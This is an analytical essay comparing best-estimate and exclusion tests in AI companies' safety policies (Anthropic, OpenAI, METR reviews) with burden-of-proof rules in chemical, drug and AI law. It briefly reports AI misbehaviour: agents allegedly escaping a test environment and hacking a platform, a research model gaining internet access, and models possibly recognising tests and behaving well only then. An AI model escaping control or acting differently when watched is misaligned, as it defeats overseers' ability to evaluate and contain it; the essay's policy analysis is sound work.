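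In statistical terms, a model is in this zone when the limit lies between the lower and upper bounds on its risk. Under a best-estimate test, a model in the zone is acceptable if the best estimate of its risk is below the limit. An exclusion test treats every model in the zone as unacceptable, while a regulator who must prove danger before acting has to treat them all as acceptable. Anthropic's old rule was an exclusion test, so it would have ruled out more models as the zone widened.

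The consequences of failing to rule out a capability were also about to become more serious. Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, but expected them to include protection against governments trying to steal its models. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had to meet such a standard whenever it could not rule out a capability might have to stop developing new models. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

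Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are close to an exclusion test. For each capability threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, ideally to an outside body with the power to reject it. Anthropic commits to staying in line with these recommendations only if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

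Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months to inform its own decisions. Each report rates the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and includes a *risk-benefit determination* of whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If the argument depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve the decision. Anthropic also requires outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

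Anthropic published the first *Risk Report* (2026) in February, along with the new policy. The report rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI and from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". It rated new types of weapon, which could cause far more damage than Covid-19, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because it kept the company in a position to do useful things such as developing safety practices and informing the world about AI.

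The rating for new weapons shows how much the standard had changed. Suppose "low" means a best estimate of 1 in 10,000 and "substantial uncertainty" means the risk could be a hundred times higher. The risk could then be as high as 1 in 100, which would fail a test that required ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000. Anthropic gave no numbers for either phrase, so readers cannot tell whether the rating would have passed such a test.

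### Was the rule flawed or just inconvenient?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a personal capacity. He had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. In 2023, he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, to develop the idea of such policies.

Karnofsky's main argument was that the old policy assumed a single line between safe and dangerous models. A company would stop at the line, show the world its evidence and persuade governments to act. In practice, a company may be unable to show that a risk is low and still be far from able to convince others that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real. Karnofsky expected that a company that stopped alone on such evidence would probably seem to be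 raising a false alarm, while its competitors carried on.

Karnofsky also thought the old rule distorted Anthropic's work. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the required defences in that time without drastically slowing development or pausing it, potentially for years. He wrote that this prospect put "distortive pressure" on risk assessment. The people who run a test have a strong reason to find that the model passes if failing would mean halting development.

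Karnofsky acknowledged that the policy had helped Anthropic block weapons-related requests. This needed co-operation from many teams with other priorities, and he believed that the company would not have managed it without a rule. He wanted to reduce risk as much as possible for a given cost to the business, which is closer to a cost-benefit test than to a fixed limit. He also noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

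Critics replied that Anthropic had relaxed the test just as it became hard to pass. The dates support this criticism, since Anthropic admitted its difficulty with the AI-research threshold two weeks before it dropped the policy containing that threshold. The current policy replaces the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher with one that is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. A clarification in April 2026 specified that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which would be easier to double. Karnofsky thought it fair to worry that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he considered rigid commitments risky too, because nobody can predict which will turn out to be right.

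Some of the new rules are stricter, however. Anthropic must now assess the risk from misaligned models in every risk report, whereas before it could wait until a model crossed a threshold. Its analysis also covers models that it uses internally and does not plan to sell.

Karnofsky's argument is a good reason for a company not to pause alone whenever the evidence is unclear. It is a weaker reason for giving up the exclusion test, because a company can change the consequence of failing the test while keeping the test itself. When a drug fails the heart-rhythm test, for example, the maker has to monitor patients more closely but can often still sell it. Anthropic could have kept the requirement to rule out a dangerous capability and replaced the unattainable safeguards with outside review or a delay. The public would then have had a clear record of the dangers the company could no longer rule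 out.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's reviews are the best available check on how Anthropic uses evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

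Because most of the tests had become too easy for the model, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five participants initially chose a different one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

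That was inaccurate, because one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no, but dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because Anthropic was expected to correct the text.

Even a unanimous no from 16 people would rule out very little. If they were a random sample of informed staff, the 95% upper bound on the share who would say yes would be 17%. The table shows the bound under different ways of counting the five employees who first answered differently.

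| How to count the answers | Yes answers | 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone as a no | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Without the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| The missing answer as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| First answers, before the follow-up | 5 of 16 | 55% |

These are bounds on opinion within the company, and the answers reveal little about the probability that the model could do the job. An employee who put that probability at 45% would tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, so the result would be a unanimous no even if all 16 thought there was a 30% chance. Surveying 1,000 people would not help, because the lowest range would still extend to 50%. Anthropic wanted to rule a capability out, but its question could show only that staff thought it less likely than not. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people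 enter any percentage.

METR found other reasons why the answers might understate the risk. Anthropic mentioned ASL-4 in the survey's title and explained in the opening line that it would use the results to help rule that level in or out. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so any answers that were mistakenly low stayed in the results. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

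METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. That error would lead people to overrate a model, so an answer of "no" from them would be more reassuring. But METR was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a new model guessed what it could do with better tools.

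Anthropic reasoned that a model that cannot fully automate AI research poses little risk of this kind. METR pointed out that AI might speed up progress enormously just by running all the experiments and analysing the results, while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic had therefore ruled out an extreme capability when a lesser one could be dangerous, and no survey could have filled that gap in the argument. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research.

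METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. This was good evidence, but most of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

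METR's independence was also limited. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing from it.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Choosing the higher of two plausible ratings moves from a best estimate towards an upper bound, but nobody outside the company can tell how far, because the ratings have no numbers attached.

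Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment argument into eight main claims. In two of them, Anthropic claims that the expected (mean) harm is low from known misalignment and from severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that appears only in certain contexts. Another claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned in all contexts without anyone knowing. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each of these makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

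Combining several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose experience with earlier models leaves a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, and the tests would miss 30% of misaligned models. A clean result then reduces the chance to about 3%. But Anthropic bases its belief that its earlier models were well behaved partly on similar tests, which found nothing wrong with them. If models can recognise these tests and behave well during them, both lines of evidence fail together and the chance stays near 10%. Anthropic lists this possibility among the argument's limitations.

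Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning more easily than the underlying evidence. As before, Anthropic had a veto and did not use it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he called the August edition a moderately positive update overall. Disclosure is a real advantage of the new policy, because a company that only has to describe its risks can admit to a problem without stopping work. If it had to pass a strict test, it would have a reason to publish only what helped it pass.

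### Just under two

The August report also covered the speed of AI research, where what the public learned depended on the choice between a best estimate and an upper bound. Under Anthropic's policy, a threshold applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products, and that research was significantly faster as a result. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two.

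*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was true of its best estimate, but an exclusion test would have required it to tell the public that it could not rule out a doubling.

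In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to go off before the risk is high.

METR published a fuller assessment on the same day, after working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

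The best estimate is therefore just below the threshold of two, and the upper end of the interval is far above it. Treating the interval as a range of beliefs gives roughly a 40% chance of a doubling. The lower end is well above one, so on this analysis the data do rule out the possibility that nothing had changed.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and may be a poor guide to messier work. These doubts could move a best estimate up or down, but they only make an exclusion test harder to pass, because each one widens the range that the company would have to rule out.

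Other researchers cannot easily resolve these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers who want to apply a stricter test than METR's have to do so without that evidence.

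Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also noted that the company had just told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

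The word "expect" in the policy made this possible. It lets the company act on a forecast before it has the evidence, which is useful when progress is fast and measurement is slow. But a forecast is a best estimate. A rule that applied whenever Anthropic could not rule out a doubling would have taken effect by August at the latest, since the company had already described a doubling as plausible in its private report.

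Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to get outside review of risk reports with significant redactions, but does not require it to stop. The company's most demanding recommendations for the industry also apply from that point. These include a strong argument, made to "very high evidentiary standards", that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The standards are high because AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence.

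Such an argument will be hard to make. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses METR's finding that no visible bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. If the best estimate rises while the uncertainty around it grows, the upper bound rises faster than either.

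### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI moved towards structured arguments in the same month. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to release. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

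Reviewing models before staff use them fills a gap in policies that concentrate on public release, because a model that could sabotage research or escape control is also dangerous inside the company. OpenAI's safety cases amount to an exclusion test if reviewers must hold a model back when its case is inconclusive, since the team that wants to proceed then has the burden of proof. If reviewers may accept the most likely interpretation instead, a safety case is a well-organised best estimate.

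### The decisions compared

The table shows the result of both tests for each decision. A cost-benefit test could have supported almost any of these decisions, because the companies described the benefits in words rather than numbers and outsiders cannot check whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

| Decision | What the company knew | Best-estimate test | Exclusion test | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
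| Anthropic, May 2025: Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons | Uplift of about 2.5 against a limit of 2.8; upper end at least 4.4 | Passes | Fails | Released the model with ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI, July 2025: ChatGPT agent and biological weapons | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice | Unclear | Fails | Released it with safeguards for High capability |
| Google DeepMind, August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and similar weapons | Early-warning level reached, threshold still under investigation | Unclear | Fails | Released it with extra safeguards |
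| Anthropic, February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 and entry-level research | 15 of 16 staff eventually put the chance below 50%; most tests at the top of their scale | Passes | Fails | Declared the threshold not crossed, but published a sabotage report |
| Anthropic, February 2026: new types of weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Passes if "low" is below the limit | Probably fails | Continued, citing a cost-benefit test |
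| Anthropic, August 2026: misaligned models | Risk "low", up from "very low" | Passes if "low" is below the limit | Unclear, with no upper bound stated | Raised the rating and continued |
| Anthropic, August 2026: speed of AI research | Central estimate just under 2, with more than 2 plausible | Passes | Fails | Told the public that the speed-up was below 2 |
| Anthropic, November 2026: speed of AI research | METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 | Passes narrowly on current models | Fails | Declared the threshold met, based on expected progress |

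## Who must prove what in law, from chemicals to frontier AI

When AI companies could not tell whether a model was dangerous, their own policies determined what happened next. In older industries, the law usually settles this in advance by giving one side the burden of proof and setting a *standard of proof*, which is how sure the decision-maker must be to rule for that side.

Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Scientists think there is a 30% chance that a chemical carries a risk of 1 in 100 and a 70% chance that it is harmless. If a regulator must show that the risk is probably above the limit, the chemical stays on sale. If the maker must show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, the chemical comes off the market. But if the maker only had to show that the risk is probably below the limit, the chemical would stay on sale, so shifting the burden without raising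 the standard would change nothing. The burden alone decides the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced or there isn't any.

### Benzene: the regulator must show a significant risk

Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 ppm. In one study, three of 594 workers exposed to 2 to 9 ppm had died of leukaemia, compared with an expected 0.2. But the three had probably handled other carcinogens, and the study found no leukaemia deaths among workers exposed to much more benzene.

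OSHA relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, which assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise. Like the Delaney Clause for food additives, this was an exclusion test with a threshold of zero, but OSHA softened it by setting the limit only as low as companies could manage without ruining the industry.

The court struck down the new limit in 1980. The lead opinion held that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. This put the burden of proof on the regulator. It is a best-estimate test that uses the median, because a risk is more likely than not to exceed a threshold when its median estimate is above that threshold. The opinion also let OSHA use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, which makes the burden easier to meet.

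The court gave two examples of what "significant" means. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well. These risks differ by a factor of a million, but the first is for a single drink and the second is for regular exposure. Someone who drank five glasses of that water a day for 70 years would face a risk of about 1 in 8,000. The court said its requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA has since used 1 in 1,000 over a working life as its guide.

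The risk from benzene may have been close to that level even by the industry's figures. An industry witness calculated that exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. For each worker, that is a risk of death of at most 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career.

OSHA then did the calculation it had earlier called impossible. In 1987, it estimated that 45 years of exposure to 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and it again lowered the limit to 1 ppm. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposure above 1 ppm during the delay would eventually kill between 30 and 490 people. The court's demand for numbers led OSHA to justify the same limit much better, but workers bore the risk while OSHA did so.

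Once OSHA shows that a toxic substance poses a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as is feasible, and it does not have to apply a cost-benefit test. Justice Lewis Powell wanted such a test, according to ELR's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*., but the court rejected that requirement a year later in a case about cotton dust, described in LSU Law's *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards*.

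### Drugs and pesticides: the maker must show safety

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The FDA must refuse a drug if the company's tests "do not show that such drug is safe". In practice, the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, so the manufacturer has to show that they do. If there is too little evidence to compare them, the FDA must refuse the drug.

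A legal test's default outcome matters as much as its wording. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. If Kelsey had needed to show that the drug was probably harmful, it would have gone on sale. In 1962, Congress replaced the automatic clearance with a requirement for explicit approval.

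For pesticide residues in food, the EPA must find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure. According to a University of Pittsburgh lecture, this total includes other sources, such as use in homes, and the EPA must also consider other chemicals that harm the body in the same way. Regulators usually find a dose that does not harm animals and divide it by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people. The law adds another factor of ten to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. The EPA therefore applies "reasonable certainty" through safety margins, without a stated confidence level.

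The case of the insecticide chlorpyrifos shows how this standard applies when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2007, environmental groups petitioned the EPA to ban it from food, citing harm to children's brains. The EPA refused in 2017, arguing that the science was unresolved. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not keep allowing residues on food for that reason, because it could allow them only if it found them safe. The EPA then revoked permission for all food uses. Another court reversed that in 2023 because the EPA had not properly considered keeping permission for 11 crops on which it thought the insecticide might be safe to use.

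The same kind of uncertainty that had protected benzene counted against chlorpyrifos, but the ban came 14 years after the petition. Placing the burden of proof on the maker has its full effect before a product goes on sale, but once farmers rely on the product, someone usually has to sue to enforce that burden.

### No data, no market

Lawyers distinguish the *burden of production*, which is the duty to supply evidence, from the *burden of persuasion*, which determines who loses if that evidence is inconclusive. A law can assign the two burdens to different parties.

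The 1976 US law on industrial chemicals put most of both burdens on regulators. The EPA generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, before it could require tests. By 2005, according to Congress's Government Accountability Office, the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when its reviews began. Companies had little reason to run tests that might give the EPA grounds to act. Congress strengthened the law in 2016.

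The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, moved the burden of production to companies. Under the heading "No data, no market", REACH bans the sale of a chemical in quantities of a tonne or more per year unless the maker or importer has registered it and supplied safety data. Larger quantities require more data. By 2018, the final deadline for existing chemicals, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

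Much of the data was inadequate. In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency closely examined 286 registrations and found important gaps in 211. It had partly targeted chemicals of concern, so the share among all registrations was probably lower. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened registrations for the highest-volume chemicals and found that about a third broke the rules. The chemicals generally stayed on the market while the agency asked for the missing information. The EU later raised the minimum share of registrations that the agency must check from 5% to 20%.

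REACH produced far more information than the American law did, but registering a chemical does not mean that regulators have approved it. Authorities generally still have to show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it. Likewise, requiring a safety report for an AI product achieves little unless someone checks the report and can stop the product if the report is inadequate.

### AI law in Europe, California and New York

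The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

Developers who sign the code must define measurable risk tiers for each main danger, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The tiers are based on a model's capabilities and may also use risk estimates. A developer may go ahead only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable" after adding a safety margin for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The code's examples of these include incomplete tests and safeguards that people find ways around.

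This is a best-estimate test with a margin whose size could decide the outcome. In Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, the best estimate was about 2.5 and the limit was 2.8, so any margin above 12% would have turned a pass into a fail. The code sets no minimum margin, confidence level or numerical limit on risk.

Under the code, development or release should wait by default if the evidence is inconclusive. But the developer defines the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office by the time it releases the model, but it doesn't need approval. The European Commission can demand more information, run its own tests, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The developer therefore bears the burden of production, but whether it also bears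 the burden of persuasion depends on how willing the Commission is to reject a weak argument.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord's terms included "police yourselves", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

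California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, for example for misleading the public about catastrophic risk or ignoring their own framework.

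SB 53 makes it easier for outsiders to see which test a developer uses, but leaves the choice of test to the developer. It does not limit the risk, require a safety margin or prevent a release when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer could therefore comply by publishing and following a framework that allows a best-estimate test on the median.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

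Even those bans did not require developers to rule the risk out. Deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" normally means weighing it against the benefits and the cost of precautions, and the state would have had to prove a violation in court. A developer with inconclusive evidence could probably have gone ahead.

### The proposals of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would shift more of this power to government. He wrote that people can never reduce the risks of AI to zero but can make them "very small" with the right choices, though he did not say how small in numbers.

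According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter for investors, the proposal would make developers assess models when training or internal use begins. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would check models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. An agency could block a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards, even during training and even if no danger was imminent. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train".

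An agency would have to decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions, and the design of that process would determine how strict the law is. If the agency had to prove the safeguards inadequate, it could face the same difficulty OSHA did with benzene. Requiring the developer to prove them adequate would make the law work more like drug approval.

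Another part of the plan places no burden of proof on anyone. Amodei proposes a waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Because the delay is fixed, a company can't avoid it by producing a favourable estimate. But the delay also ends on schedule even if the evidence is unfavourable, so it reduces the risk only if people use the time to look for problems and can act on what they find.

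On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for continuing to build smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on these limits and raise them over time, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Passing each capability threshold would "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

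The word "demonstrating" puts the burden of proof on the developer, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the limit should stay where it is. This is closer to an exclusion test than anything in SB 53. But Altman and Brockman do not define "sufficient", and Parekh notes that they name no government role or means of enforcement. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and has no established connection to the probability of a catastrophe. Downes's commentary on the essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if companies can raise the limits whenever they like, but less so if they have to convince someone else first.

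On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. The complaint also states that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (quoted in Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

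The suit asks for something like an exclusion test, but the plaintiffs have the burden of proof. In a civil case, they normally have to show that their claims are more likely than not to be true. They can do this without showing that a catastrophe is probable, because a court could find that a company is probably running a 10% risk and that 10% is far too high. The executives' own warnings are therefore useful evidence. Under one test that California courts use for unfair business practices, a judge weighs the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, so the benefits of AI would also count. The court had not ruled, and no defendant had responded, when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the next day.

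| Law or proposal | Who sets the threshold | Test it implies | Evidence required | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | Best estimate plus a safety margin | Framework and model report sent to the AI Office | The developer should wait, but makes the judgement itself |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Whichever the developer chooses | Published framework and assessments, reports to the state | The release can go ahead |
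| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | Whichever the developer chooses | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | The release can go ahead |
| Amodei's plan | A government agency | Not specified | Risk assessments and outside tests | Depends on who has the burden before the agency |
| Altman and Brockman's plan | AI companies, by agreement | Close to an exclusion test | A demonstration that safeguards are sufficient | The limit stays in place, but nobody enforces it |
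| The nonprofits' suit | A judge | Plaintiffs must show that the conduct is unlawful | Evidence presented in court | Development continues |

### Would strict rules protect the largest companies?

A common objection is that a heavy burden of proof helps the companies that can best afford it. A $20 million safety case would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.04% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $40 million in revenue half. Established companies may also get to help write the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls its own regulator.

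Lawmakers can exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so an exemption based on capability is safer than one based on revenue. Amodei's capability thresholds would work this way. They would also restrict the leading companies first, because those companies reach new capabilities first.

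Sharing evidence can also reduce the cost. A generic drug maker can rely on the original manufacturer's safety trials, and REACH requires companies that register the same chemical to share animal tests. An AI regulator could publish tests and accept results from similar models, although two models differ more than two batches of the same chemical do.

The objection is stronger against a freeze on new models. If existing products stay on sale while nobody can introduce better ones, the current leaders keep their customers. Karpf's criticism also applies to any rule that lets companies choose the tests, including the weak rules now in force. Both points are reasons to have an independent body set the standard and to apply it to existing models too.

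### Between the two burdens

A law can start with the burden of proof on the regulator and shift it to the developer once a set condition is met. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, does this for substances on its authorisation list. Once authorities have shown that a substance is especially hazardous and added it to the list, companies must stop using it unless they get permission. To get permission, they must show that they control the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

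The EU's AI Act similarly shifts the burden of proof to the developer. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risks, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission must reject the argument if it is not well supported. Inconclusive evidence therefore leaves the extra duties in place, although it does not stop a release.

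The trigger for shifting the burden of proof should not depend only on the test that the developer hopes to pass. If the trigger is a test finding a dangerous ability, and the test misses 20% of the models that have it, the stricter rules won't apply to those models. Computing power is easier to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. An early-warning capability set well below the dangerous level would be a more relevant trigger, as long as failing to rule that capability out also counts as meeting it.

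Another option is to approve a product provisionally and monitor it. The Benzene opinion suggested this for exposures below OSHA's limit, where medical tests could show whether the limit was too high. OSHA later followed that approach in cottonseed mills. Officials found too little evidence of a significant risk there to justify a lower dust limit, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing. Medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers to protect the most susceptible and to collect better evidence. An appeals court upheld a monitoring requirement even though OSHA had not shown a significant risk.

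Monitoring works only if the regulator can act on bad results. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that the company ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the company contested its withdrawal. Approval had in effect moved the burden of proof to the FDA. A provisional approval that expires unless the developer renews it would keep the burden on the developer.

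For AI, monitoring is best suited to harms that start small. Suppose a model causes one serious incident per million users each month. A one-month trial with 10,000 users would miss the problem 99% of the time. A trial with 3 million users would probably reveal it, but about three incidents would happen during the trial. That may be acceptable for fraud or minor cyberattacks, but not for an engineered pandemic. A developer also can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run it, because anyone with a copy can keep using it.

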